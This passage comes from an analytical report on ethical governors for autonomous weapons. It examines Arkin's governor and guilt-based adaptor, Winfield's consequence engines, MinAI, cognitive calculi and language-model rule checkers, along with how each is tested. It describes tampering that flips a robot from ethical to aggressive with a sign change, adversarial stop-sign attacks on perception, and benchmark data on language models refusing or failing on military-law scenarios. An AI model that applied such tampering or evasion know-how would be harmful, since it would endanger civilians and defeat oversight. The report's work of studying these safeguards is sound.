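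The table also leaves out the strike's chance of success. Suppose it permits one civilian death for a bomb with a 90% chance of destroying a convoy. If the bomb is unavailable, the governor would permit the same death for a Hellfire missile with a 20% chance. Repeating the attack until it succeeded, with one civilian death each time, would kill an average of 1.1 civilians with the bomb and five with the missile. The expected advantage falls as the algorithm moves to weaker weapons, but the permitted harm stays the same. An engineer could correct this by lowering the necessity level for weapons that are less likely to work.

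Correcting for timing is harder. In the scenario, the convoy's necessity level reflects what planners knew about the mission area before the flight. Destroying the convoy would bring a much larger advantage if it turned out to be carrying the only fuel for an imminent attack, and perhaps almost none if a ceasefire were an hour away. To update the level during the mission, the system would have to understand both sides' plans, or a person would have to supply the new value.

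In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of attempts to build ethical machines, Nallur (2020) asserts that no known ethical governor could perform the inference needed to assess proportionality. He doesn't test the claim, but the prototype supports it. Its software looks up a cell that a person filled in beforehand and makes no inference about whether the harm is excessive. The table is in effect a record of that person's earlier judgement about broad classes of attack. Although they had time to think and consult lawyers, which a commander under fire often lacks, they knew nothing about the taxi.

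This hardly matters in the first column. If an attack on a lawful target is expected to cause no civilian harm, the military advantage has nothing to outweigh, and a table can express the law accurately. In the other columns, the table replaces the judgement about the individual attack with a judgement about its category. A cautious designer could therefore let the weapon fire on its own only when the estimate of civilian harm is zero and send every other case to a commander, much as the casualty cut-off did for US forces. The convoy strike would then have gone to a person, who could have decided to wait for the taxi to leave. But this rule relies heavily on the estimate of zero, and a drone that failed to detect anyone in the taxi would still fire without a commander's approval.

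## Simulating outcomes before acting and checking them afterwards

The prototype estimates harm as if people will stay where they are, so it doesn't account for a taxi driving off or bystanders running towards the wounded. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and his colleagues have built small robots that choose their actions by simulating how others will move.

### How a consequence engine works

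Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the component that does this a consequence engine. It contains a simulator with a model of the robot, the people near it and their surroundings. In plain pseudocode, it works like this:

```
every half second:
    read the positions and headings of the robot and the people
    for each action the robot could take next:
        simulate the robot taking it while the others move
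        score the danger to the robot and to each person
    if the people are equally safe whatever the robot does:
        output the actions that are safe for the robot
    else:
        output the actions with the least danger to people
```

Suppose a robot and a person are both approaching a hole in the ground. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

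| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The engine selects "ahead right", so the robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole. A simple rule against colliding with people would block the only action that helps her.

Arkin's governor matches its rules to a description of the present scene, and not firing always counts as ethical. The consequence engine scores standing still like any other action, and here the score is 10. That suits a robot whose job is to protect people, but in a weapon the engine could score holding fire as the worst option and recommend an attack that the law forbids. For example, killing a prisoner is unlawful even if a simulation predicts that it would save lives. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, quoted in Robohub's *How ethical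 is your ethical robot?* (2015), accepts that Winfield's robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of an action, but not that it can choose the right action all things considered.

A designer could avoid this problem by keeping the legal prohibitions and using the engine only to veto attacks. Another article by Winfield on Robohub, a robotics news site, describes the engine as blocking bad actions without choosing what the robot does. In the experiments, however, the engine ranked the possible moves, and the robot left its route to carry out the best one.

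### The robot and the hole

Winfield's group used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot had a consequence engine, and a second stood in for a person. The second robot couldn't detect the hole, but it steered away from obstacles, so the first robot could deflect it by getting in its way.

The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real time, so in half a second it could simulate the next 10 seconds for each of 30 possible moves.

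The first robot avoided the hole in every run when it was alone. When the second robot headed for the hole, the first one left its route, deflected the second robot and then continued to its goal, also in every run. Winfield and colleagues don't state how many runs these two trials had.

The third trial had 33 runs and two robots at risk, both the same distance from the hole. The first robot rescued at least one of them in 19 runs (about 58%), including both in 3 runs (9%), and rescued neither in the other 14. The engine scored the danger to each equally, so the first robot dithered, trying to reach both at once and arriving too late. Its successes depended on chance, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time. The engine therefore sometimes detected danger to one before the other, and the first robot went to that one.

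A tie-breaking rule would probably have helped, but Winfield and colleagues deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics rather than engineering. It is reasonable to want ethicists involved, but leaving the tie unbroken was also a choice, and it is hard to defend ethically when tossing a coin would treat both fairly and probably save someone more often.

The robots had to perceive very little. Tracking cameras supplied everyone's position, and the researchers had programmed the hole into the simulator, so the robots couldn't respond to changes in their environment. If the researchers had left the hole out, the engine would have scored a path through it as safe. Arkin's governor had the same problem with the cemetery that was missing from its map.

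Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used the same idea with two humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human. The other robot predicted where the human was going by comparing the direction of the human's gaze with two possible destinations. It then considered up to five places to go, including three along the human's predicted path. It avoided a dangerous spot when it had no reason to go there, but went there when the human ordered it to. It also stopped the human from walking into danger, even when it had to approach the danger or delay carrying out an order to do so.

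This version changed course only if the best option scored at least 0.2 more than the next best, so small errors in the scores didn't make it switch back and forth. The margin would not necessarily solve the problem of two people at risk. A robot already heading to one of them would keep going, but if the two rescues tied before it started, it would carry on with its errand. Vanderelst and Winfield used only one stand-in human, so they didn't test this.

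### Turning the ethical robot into a harmful one

The ability to predict what will help someone is also the ability to predict what will hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a game in which a stand-in human had to walk to the correct one of two buttons. A robot assistant knew the answer and could point to a button, go to one itself or do nothing. The engine calculated how good each predicted outcome was for the human (q_h) and for the robot (q_e), and one line of code combined these into a final score q. The researchers changed only that line:

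| Robot | Final score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q = q_h | Points out the correct button if the human is heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | q = q_e | Goes to the correct button itself, even if it blocks the human |
| Aggressive | q = −q_h | Points out the wrong button if the human is heading for the correct one |

The aggressive robot differs from the ethical one by a minus sign. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. They consider encrypting the rules or checking them against a secure server, but think determined hackers could steal the keys.

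Tampering with Arkin's rule checker would be less dangerous in one respect, because the checker can only block attacks and disabling it would let through whatever the controller proposed. But the governor also searches for the release position that would do the least harm, and changing "least" to "most" would make it search for the most harmful strike.

The argument is stronger against engines that can initiate actions than against safeguards in general. A weapon without a governor is no safer from hackers, since they can alter its controller instead. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a robot whose ethical rules fail authentication could continue without them. That might be acceptable for a robot shop assistant, but a weapon whose rules fail authentication should not be able to fire.

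### What a proof about the engine covers

Model checking can rule out errors in an engine's logic, which testing can't, because it explores every possible run of a given program and checks whether a stated property holds in all of them. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied this method to a consequence engine, which they had to rewrite in a Java-based framework. The method also requires a finite number of situations, so they replaced the arena with a 5 by 5 grid. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two simulated humans had a 50% chance per step of moving towards a hole in the centre.

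The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and a human. It did prove the narrower property that a human never falls in if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to the human.

A probabilistic model checker then calculated that the first human never fell into the hole, while the second fell in with a probability of about 72%. This was largely because the robot always moved first to the far corner, the nearest square to its goal that it could safely reach, which put the hole between it and the second human. Neither human was in detectable danger when the robot made this move, and the engine looked only one action ahead. An action can therefore pass the ethical check and still leave the robot with no good action afterwards.

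Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, and the model checker tried every combination of four possible outcomes for each: the human falls in the hole, the human collides with something, the robot falls in the hole, and the robot collides with something. Each action has 16 combinations, so the four actions together have 16^4 = 65,536. Whenever the engine selected an action predicted to put the human in the hole, all the other actions were predicted to do so too.

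This guarantee is useful, but it covers only how the engine chooses given the simulator's predictions. If a faulty simulator predicted that every action was harmless, the human could still fall in. The proof would still hold, because the engine would never choose an action with a worse prediction over one with a better prediction. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the capabilities of the simulator limit any such system. They also note that their engine can't represent context, so it treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. Extending the proof to real outcomes would require empirical evidence that the simulator predicts them accurately.

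### What a battlefield version would have to predict

A hole is dangerous to everyone, so the robot could protect every human. On a battlefield, the engine would have to count some deaths as harm and others as the purpose of the attack. A simulator can predict that a bomb will reach a man in a field, but not whether he is a farmer or a soldier. For that, the engine would still need the perception system's uncertain classification λ, and an error in λ could make it count a farmer's death as the purpose of the attack or a soldier's death as harm.

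A governor that simulates outcomes would also need a model of how people react. For their humanoid robot, Vanderelst and Winfield assumed that the human walked in a straight line, stopped within half a metre of the robot and preferred to have orders followed. They call the human model potentially the most challenging part of the design, but think it is feasible for robots with narrow uses, including military ones, because the model only has to match the robot's complexity and field of use. Their examples include a shop robot that predicts when to approach a customer and a nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting her.

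Those examples are weak support for simulating outcomes in war. Customers and patients mostly behave in routine ways and have no reason to deceive the robot. After an explosion, people may run, lie down, go back for a child or help the wounded. If five people each had three plausible reactions, there would be 243 (3^5) possible outcomes for each action, or 7,290 for 30 actions. A fast enough computer could simulate all of these, but someone would still have to estimate how likely each one was.

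Designers could replace hand-written assumptions with a learned world model, a network trained on recordings to predict how a scene will develop. The recordings would have to include civilians under attack, and people in another town might react differently from those recorded. The network could also make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar scenes, as perception networks do. Designers would have to check its predictions against real events, as they would for any combat simulation.

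Errors in prediction matter less if there is time to correct them. Winfield's e-puck modelled the other robot as continuing in a straight line, which wasn't quite accurate, but the engine ran again every half second and the error shrank as the robots approached each other. An attacker may be unable to correct an error after releasing a bomb. If the bomb takes 30 seconds to land, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second could be 42 metres from where they were at release, and a taxi travelling at 40 km/h could be about 330 metres away. A weapon that can steer away in flight reduces this problem if it can still detect the people and has somewhere safe to go.

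The engine starts its simulations from the objects it has detected, so they leave out a fighter hidden behind a wall. It could simulate many possible hiding places, but which ones are likely depends on the enemy's intentions and what it knows about the weapon. The enemy could also exploit the engine's predictable behaviour. In the e-puck experiments, anyone able to send a decoy towards the hole could have drawn the robot off its route.

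Some of the most serious harm occurs long after a strike. For example, destroying an electricity substation might cause a hospital to lose power that night, when its generator runs out of fuel. The e-puck's engine simulated 10 seconds ahead. With the same amount of computation, it could simulate a minute ahead for only five actions, or five minutes ahead for one. A faster computer would extend these limits, but predicting the hospital's power supply requires information about fuel deliveries and repairs, which a model of moving objects doesn't contain. Dennis and Fisher similarly point out that simulation can predict safety outcomes but isn't effective for establishing risks to people's autonomy.

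Winfield, Michael and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, including these, when they reviewed the field in *Machine Ethics*. All five took place in constrained laboratory settings with very limited ethics. The review also notes that robots have difficulty perceiving risk and context accurately, even in a controlled environment.

A much narrower engine seems more realistic for a weapon. It could extrapolate the paths of vehicles and people that the sensors have detected, and veto an attack if any of them might enter the hazard area before impact. This would let a drone wait for an approaching bus to cross a bridge, but it would not protect people the sensors had missed.

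### The ethical adaptor

Any method of prediction will sometimes be wrong. Arkin's ethical adaptor compares the damage from each strike with the governor's estimate. Arkin and colleagues base the adaptor on a variable they call guilt, though they note that the robot doesn't feel anything. According to Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots*, the adaptor is meant to make events that raise this variable less likely to recur.

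After a strike, the robot estimates the actual damage from its own sensors, reports from ground commanders and any other available intelligence. It considers three types of damage: noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings. Guilt increases if, for any type i:

actual damage d_i − estimated damage d̂_i > limit t_i

If the limit for noncombatant casualties is zero, a single unexpected casualty is enough. Criticism from an operator can also raise the level. The amount added is:

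Guilt = a(β − θ)

Here β is the severity of the event, θ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission, and a is a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on military necessity. The formula comes from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, in which a(β − θ) determines the probability that a person will feel guilty. Arkin's group uses it to calculate the amount of guilt instead. To calculate β, the adaptor adds up four weighted components and any amount from the operator.

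In a simulated test, an unmanned rotorcraft patrols between two kill zones with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit after estimating that there will be no civilian casualties or excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then find that the bomb has killed two noncombatants, and the robot detects that it has badly damaged a civilian building. The mission has medium military necessity, so a is 0.75:

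| Component | Weight | Value in the test | Guilt added (× 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what necessity allows | 50 | 1 | 37.5 |
| Damage to buildings beyond what necessity allows | 25 | 1 | 18.75 |
| Total | | | 57.75 |

The printed calculation doesn't subtract θ, which is the same as setting it to zero. The value of 1 for excess casualties represents one step on a damage scale, from none to low, not one person. The two deaths themselves add only 1.5.

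Each class of weapon has its own guilt limit, and more destructive weapons have lower limits. The total of 57.75 exceeds the limit for the bombs, so the adaptor disables them for the rest of the mission. In the second kill zone, the robot has to use a Hellfire missile. The strike again causes more noncombatant casualties than estimated, and guilt reaches the maximum of 100. The adaptor then disables every weapon, although the robot can still do reconnaissance. Guilt can't fall during a mission, so the weapons stay disabled until an operator overrides the adaptor or someone reviews the mission after the robot returns.

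Arkin and colleagues chose all these numbers arbitrarily for a proof of concept, but the infinite weight could easily make the formula fail in real software. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0 × ∞ gives "not a number", and testing whether that exceeds a limit returns false. If an engineer copied the sum without handling this case, the adaptor would never disable a weapon unless there were friendly casualties.

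### Harm that adds little or no guilt

High military necessity lowers the penalty. In the test settings, a is 1 for low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. If the same event happened repeatedly, with two deaths each time, the totals would be:

| Necessity | After one strike | After two | After three | Strikes before all weapons are disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77 | 154 | – | 2 |
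| Medium | 57.75 | 115.5 | – | 2 |
| High | 38.5 | 77 | 115.5 | 3 |

More civilian harm may be lawful when the military advantage is greater. But the two largest components already exclude harm that the target's necessity allows, so using the factor a counts necessity a second time. The factor also applies to unexpected harm, even though an unexpected death is equally good evidence of a faulty estimate however important the mission is.

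Harm that the governor predicted doesn't trigger the adaptor. If the estimate was ten deaths and the strike killed ten people, the difference is zero. Consistently high estimates would therefore prevent lock-outs. For most targets, they would also make the governor block more attacks, which limits the danger. But for targets at the highest necessity level, the governor's table allows even high damage, so high estimates wouldn't make it block more attacks.

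If the governor underestimated how far fragments would travel, the lock-outs should reduce the harm by forcing a switch to a smaller weapon. But if it misclassified a family home as a barracks, a Hellfire would still hit the family. The adaptor also leaves the damage estimator unchanged, and in the test its estimate for the second strike was too low again. Winfield and colleagues mention that feedback from real actions could calibrate a robot's internal model, which would address the cause more directly. Arkin's group planned to add new prohibitions through post-mission reviews, but had not implemented this by 2012.

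All of this depends on someone observing the harm. Suppose that each strike on a medium-necessity mission unexpectedly kills one civilian, adding 0.75 × (1 + 50) = 38.25 if someone discovers the death in time. Three discoveries would disable every weapon. If people discover only 30% of such deaths during the mission, the robot would kill ten civilians on average before all its weapons were disabled. People may not discover deaths under rubble, or in areas with no friendly troops, until long after the mission.

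Observers who see the bodies can also misclassify them. If a false record led the governor to treat a farmer as a combatant, an adaptor using the same record would count his death as a combatant's. Predicted and observed noncombatant casualties would both be zero, so the adaptor would not disable any of the robot's weapons.

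## Later designs and how they have been tested

Since Arkin, some designers have wanted a check that needs fewer facts than his governor does, while others have wanted one that can reason about more facts, including what people believe and intend.

### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a "minimally-just AI", or MinAI, that looks only for things nobody may attack: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, and people who are surrendering or out of action. It therefore never has to decide whether someone is a combatant. A person chooses the target, and the data about it come from outside the weapon. If the weapon detects an unexpected protected object or behaviour in the target area, a simple suppressor overrides the order and the weapon follows a "failsafe specification", whose content the article leaves open. The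 system also logs the event for later review.

Galliott and Scholz also want to add the suppressor to ordinary guided weapons, which aren't autonomous in the usual sense because they don't select their targets. One example they give is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train is crossing.

They give no formula, but the suppressor's condition amounts to:

∃x [Protected(x) ∧ InTargetArea(x) ∧ ¬Expected(x)]

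The last term lets planners attack a building that the enemy is misusing despite the red cross on its roof. Forgetting to list a protected object as expected is a safe mistake, because the suppressor then blocks the attack. But if the sensors miss a protected object, the suppressor can't respond to it and the attack can go ahead. The suppressor also can't correct planners who wrongly believe that a marked hospital is a command post, because they will have listed its red cross as expected.

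An enemy could paint red crosses on its own vehicles. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is illegal, and that comparing sightings with the Red Cross's information could expose it. They also discuss an experiment in which altered stop signs fooled a classifier every time. Other researchers found that a detector, which must find the sign in the whole image, still recognised the altered signs every time. That result concerned only one kind of alteration, so it was weak evidence that detectors are hard to fool. Later in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues altered stop signs so that a detector missed them in most video frames.

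Galliott and Scholz report no prototype or test, but some of the necessary perception software exists. The Australian news site Region (2023) described software used by researchers at UNSW Canberra that draws boxes around weapons, vehicles, red crosses and red crescents.

The best argument for MinAI is that when a suppressor misses something, the weapon is usually no more dangerous than it would be without the suppressor. But a diverted missile might do harm where it lands, and operators might check targets less carefully if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes, as some CENTCOM staff reportedly did with Maven. The argument is much weaker for a weapon that selects its own targets, because no person has judged those targets to be lawful.

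### Calculi of belief and intention

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute have developed formal languages for reasoning about mental states, which they call cognitive calculi. One of these, the deontic cognitive event calculus, adds operators to first-order logic. B(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes φ at time t, and other operators cover knowing, perceiving, intending and being obliged. The operators can be nested. In simplified notation,

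B(drone, t, I(man, t, Surrender))

means that the drone believes the man intends to surrender.

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used this calculus to encode an old principle about actions that have both good and bad effects. It permits such an action only if:

- the action is not forbidden in itself
- the good effects outweigh the bad ones by a set margin
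- the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones
- the bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

A theorem prover, which is software that searches for proofs, checks these conditions against formulas that describe the situation.

The last condition distinguishes harm that makes an attack work from harm that is a side effect, which Arkin's prototype can't do. Suppose a bomb would stop the convoy only because the wrecked taxi would block the road. The prototype would treat the deaths in the taxi as low collateral damage and allow the strike. The double-effect check would block it because the attack depends on wrecking the taxi.

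To apply the conditions, the software needs a causal model of the attack, a value for every effect and a record of what the agent intends. A robot's intentions can come from the goals in its plan, but no sensor detects a person's intentions. If a man walks towards a checkpoint with his hands half raised, the calculus can express that he intends to surrender or that he intends to throw a grenade, but the correct formula has to come from outside the calculus.

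The calculus can also treat a mistaken perception as certain. Under its standard rules, an agent knows whatever it perceives, and whatever it knows is true. If an engineer enters a classifier's output as a perception that the man is a combatant, the prover can derive that he is one, even if the classifier is wrong. Entering the output as a belief avoids this, because beliefs can be false. Later versions of the calculi also attach likelihoods to beliefs, but a likelihood from a badly calibrated network would still be wrong.

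The software treats an action as not forbidden unless it can prove otherwise, so an unmapped cemetery would have the same effect as in Arkin's prototype. In first-order logic, no program can always establish in finite time that a proof doesn't exist, so a weapon would need a time limit on the search. If the weapon treated an unfinished search as permission, a slower computer would make attacks more likely.

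Nallur traces rule-based governors to a logic-based system that Bringsjord and colleagues described in 2006, before Arkin's prototype. They found that the system was slow and that even simple contradictions made its behaviour hard to guarantee. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if one report identifies a vehicle as an ambulance and another denies it, the system can prove both that an attack is forbidden and that it isn't.

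The 2017 software reproduced the usual answers to trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley threatens several people. It permitted diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, but not pushing someone in front of it. The paper also sketched how to add the check to an existing planner, where the check would act as a kind of governor. In 2021, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola proposed guns that lock when the user intends to commit a mass shooting, and illustrated the idea with two simulations. The researchers supplied the relevant facts as formulas, so the simulations tested the system's reasoning but not whether it could recognize anyone's intentions.

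### Language models as rule checkers

A language model could take the rules of engagement, a description of the scene and a proposed attack as input, and classify the attack as allowed or forbidden. Nobody would have to translate the rules into logic, the step that led Arkin's cultural-property rule to protect a tank beside a museum. The model might also handle exceptions that no engineer had anticipated. But it wouldn't store the law as a list of constraints that a lawyer could inspect, and a small change in the wording of the description might change the verdict.

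Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly measured how well language models follow military rules, without building the models into a governor. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) presents a set of questions in 12 categories, based on the law of war, rules of engagement and the Pentagon's Joint Ethics Regulation. It tested 21 models and found systematic failures. The regulation mostly covers gifts, conflicts of interest and similar matters, so a model's overall score measures more than its knowledge of targeting.

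*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 scenarios and found significant gaps in every model's compliance with the law. The models' decisions were much worse in cities and mountains, and when one side was far stronger than the other. These conditions are common in modern war, so good results in open, evenly matched battles would offer little reassurance.

The models also sometimes refused to answer, including Claude Opus 4.6 (8.1% of the time) and Qwen3.5-397B (2.9%). Closed-source models refused every scenario linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the scenarios were equally violent. How often a model refused had little to do with how lawful its answers were.

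A governor would need a rule for when its model refuses to answer. If a refusal blocked the attack, a company's content policy could stop the weapon from firing in one region but not in another. If a refusal counted as no objection, the weapon would fire without a legal check. Blocking is safer for civilians, but a force would probably train its own model to avoid refusals.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) scores language-model agents in simulated conflicts on whether they target civilian and dual-use objects. It describes such benchmarks as necessary but insufficient, partly because they can't fully predict behaviour in real conditions. They are also only indirect evidence about rule checkers, because a model that chooses targets badly might still recognise an unlawful attack that someone else proposes. Newer models may do better at both tasks. But a written scenario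 usually states the important facts, whereas the description given to a governor might omit some, such as the presence of graves.

### What a narrower check gives up

MinAI needs the fewest facts and blocks the fewest wrongs. It would probably have stopped the attack on the hospital in Kunduz if it had stored the hospital's coordinates. It wouldn't have saved Zemari Ahmadi and his family in Kabul if nothing at the scene carried a protected sign. In Minab, it could have helped only if the weapon had recognised the building as a school despite the database. MinAI also doesn't compare civilian harm with military advantage, so it would allow a grossly disproportionate strike if no protected sign or site was in view.

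A cognitive calculus can express much more of what matters in such cases. In Kabul, the question was whether the driver intended an attack, and the calculus has an operator for intention. But the crew already believed that he did, and software that started from the same belief would probably have led to the same strike. A check that takes more facts into account can block more kinds of wrongful action, but only if its information is correct.

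A force could use both kinds of check. MinAI's prohibitions can be added to any other design, since a veto can only reduce the number of attacks. For a weapon that selects its own targets, the prohibitions seem worth having but far from enough.

### Tests that supply the facts in advance

Dennis and Fisher found that the case studies for several ethical reasoning systems either used very simple methods for interpreting evidence or relied on an "oracle" to supply it in a suitable form. One of these systems, ETHAN, chooses between plans for an unmanned aircraft. The plans arrive already labelled with the ethical principles they would affect, such as avoiding collisions with people. Akay and colleagues likewise assume that the autonomous weapon in their example has a "trusted" system for recognising and tracking targets.

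Researchers also test systems on moral dilemmas, and Nallur notes that they often count an implementation as successful if it resolves a dilemma in a particular way. Such tests can reveal errors in reasoning. But a trolley problem specifies exactly how many people are on each track, so passing it is weak evidence that a weapon would choose well when it has to count the people itself.

### DARPA's ASIMOV program

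The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is trying to make such tests more systematic. Its Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) program aims to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to carry it out. The program isn't building weapons or algorithms for controlling them. DARPA awarded seven contracts, to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). The program's manager, T. J. Klausutis, acknowledged that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

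Arkin is working on the Lockheed Martin approach. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues start with the claim that a weapon acts ethically and break it into smaller claims until simulation data can support each one. They then rate the weapon on five principles, such as responsibility and reliability. A rating of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as defined by a military lawyer, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. Optional letters mark further abilities, such as A for deliberately reducing civilian harm beyond what the law requires.

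The paper's example is the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi, from Arkin's original project. Again, the drone has already "discriminated" the convoy when the ethical problem begins. The paper proposes measuring target sensing as well, but it describes a method and gives no test results.

Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) do report results in *REBAR*. Their paper credits DARPA without naming ASIMOV, but some of them work at Kitware and Duality, which Duality AI (2025) announced were partners on ASIMOV. REBAR divides five principles into 135 observable behaviours, generates variations of a mission, and records whether the system shows each behaviour. Testers can replace the system's vision with perfect or deliberately degraded information, which helps them tell errors in perception from errors in reasoning.

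Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter in 215 configurations as it searched for military assets, such as a mobile radar. It classified civilians and enemies well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets near civilian bystanders, even in easy configurations. They conclude that it shouldn't be deployed where bystanders are likely. The result shows that a system can recognise bystanders and still fail to take them into account, a fault that an explicit rule might correct. It doesn't show how well a governor works, because the quadcopter used a simple search-and-report algorithm.

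REBAR's scoring has a serious weakness. The score for a group of behaviours is the lowest difficulty among those the system passed, and a separate "confidence" figure gives the share it passed. Diller and colleagues' worked example has two runs:

| Behaviour | Difficulty | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | Pass | Fail |
| B | 80 | Pass | Pass |
| C | 50 | Pass | Pass |
| Score | | 30 | 50 |
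| Confidence | | 100% | 67% |

Failing the easiest test raised the system's score from 30 to 50. Its average over both runs was 40, but would have been 30 if it had passed everything. Diller and colleagues accept this because the confidence figure falls, but a commander who looked only at the score would prefer the worse system.

The difficulty ratings have a similar problem. A run's difficulty is the lowest rating among factors such as rain, fog and altitude. In the example table for vehicle detection, thick fog without rain therefore rates 10 out of 100, the same as a clear day. Taking the lowest rating avoids overstating a system's successes, but it also hides whether its failures happened in hard conditions.

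DARPA doesn't appear to have published results for ASIMOV as a whole. The available evidence is limited to methods and early demonstrations, none of which amounts to certification of a weapon.

### How many trials a low failure rate requires

Even a test with no failures leaves some uncertainty about the failure rate. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

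(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. It takes about 4,700 trials if there is one failure, and about 10,500 if there are five.

Even if a model had made no mistakes in *WARBENCH*'s 136 scenarios, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.2%. For REBAR's 215 configurations, it would be 1.4%. At the pace of the first day of the Iran campaign, about 1,000 targets, a failure rate of 1.4% would mean about 14 failures a day, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about one a day.

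The number of trials can also be misleading. Suppose a simulator produces 3,000 runs by making 100 small variations of each of 30 scenes. If success depends almost entirely on the scene, the runs amount to only about 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%.

A trial can show whether the governor misses protected people only if one is present. Suppose that is true of only 1% of proposed attacks. Then 3,000 representative trials would include about 30 with a protected person, and passing all 30 would show only that the governor misses such people less than about 10% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it would have to pass 3,000 trials with protected people present. Testers can collect these cases deliberately, but to calculate the overall risk they then need to know how common each kind of case is in war.

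The hardest requirement is to make the trials representative of the conditions of use. Suppose a governor passes 3,000 trials in clear air, but 10% of real attacks take place in smoke, where it fails 5% of the time. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the upper limit that the trials seemed to establish. More trials in clear air would lower that limit without revealing the problem.

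Testers cannot take a random sample of situations from a future war. A simulator contains only the situations its designers thought to include, so it may leave out, for example, a cemetery that is missing from the map. The enemy will also look for conditions in which the weapon fails and create more of them. After an update to the perception network, some earlier trials may no longer apply, because they tested different software.

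*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* makes the related criticism that people who call autonomous weapons too unreliable to use treat reliability as a simple measure. Claims that a weapon is reliable enough can make the same mistake. A failure rate needs to come with a description of the place, the targets, the weather and the enemy's behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that certification before a contract is awarded would show the military and Congress where a system can be trusted and when it is likely to fail. This information would be more useful than a single readiness score.

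A military force could test a governor more realistically by running it during actual operations without connecting it to a weapon. Analysts would then compare its decisions with what they later learned about each target. These tests would include real smoke and real databases, but they would cover only targets that people had considered, and the analysts would need reliable records of who was there.

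### Fielding and comparison

There is no public evidence that any armed force has fielded an ethical governor, although a classified weapon could contain one. Arkin told Weng in 2017 that his prototype "was not intended to be fielded", but he hoped others might use its core ideas. His group later adapted the governor for healthcare, where a robot intervenes if, for example, a person with Parkinson's disease and their carer start shouting at each other. In 2017 the group was testing this version with people aged 50 or older, but not yet with Parkinson's patients.

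The table compares the weapon designs and the possible use of a language model:

| | Arkin's governor | MinAI | Cognitive calculi | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sensor data, databases, proposed attack | Human-selected target, sensor data, expected protected objects | Formulas for facts, beliefs, intentions and effects | Written rules, scene and proposed attack |
| Representation | True-or-false assertions and constraints | Recognised protected signs, sites and behaviours | First-order logic with operators for mental states | Text and learned weights |
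| Decision | No prohibition and at least one obligation is true, and the estimated harm is acceptable | Block if an unexpected protected object or behaviour appears | Prove that the conditions of double effect hold | Generate a verdict |
| Built | Simulated prototype | Concept only | Theorem prover and simulations | Benchmarks for models, not a governor |
| Shown | Rules work when the facts are supplied | No test reported | Expected answers to trolley problems | Gaps in knowledge of, and compliance with, military rules |

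## Limiting where and when the weapon may operate

Test results apply only to conditions like those of the test, so a weapon is more dependable if it is used only in such conditions. Defenders of autonomous weapons answer the understanding objection in a similar way, arguing that a weapon doesn't need to understand war in general if people confine it to situations simple enough for its model. For example, a gun that shoots down missiles near a warship has to distinguish an incoming missile from anything else that might fly towards the ship, but it doesn't have to recognise a funeral or a surrendering soldier. The crew can make its task easier by turning on its automatic mode only when they expect an attack.

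### What people can limit

The main limits concern the area, the duration, the type of target, the presence of civilians and a person's ability to intervene. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS adds the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. These limits differ in how much the weapon has to perceive in order to obey them:

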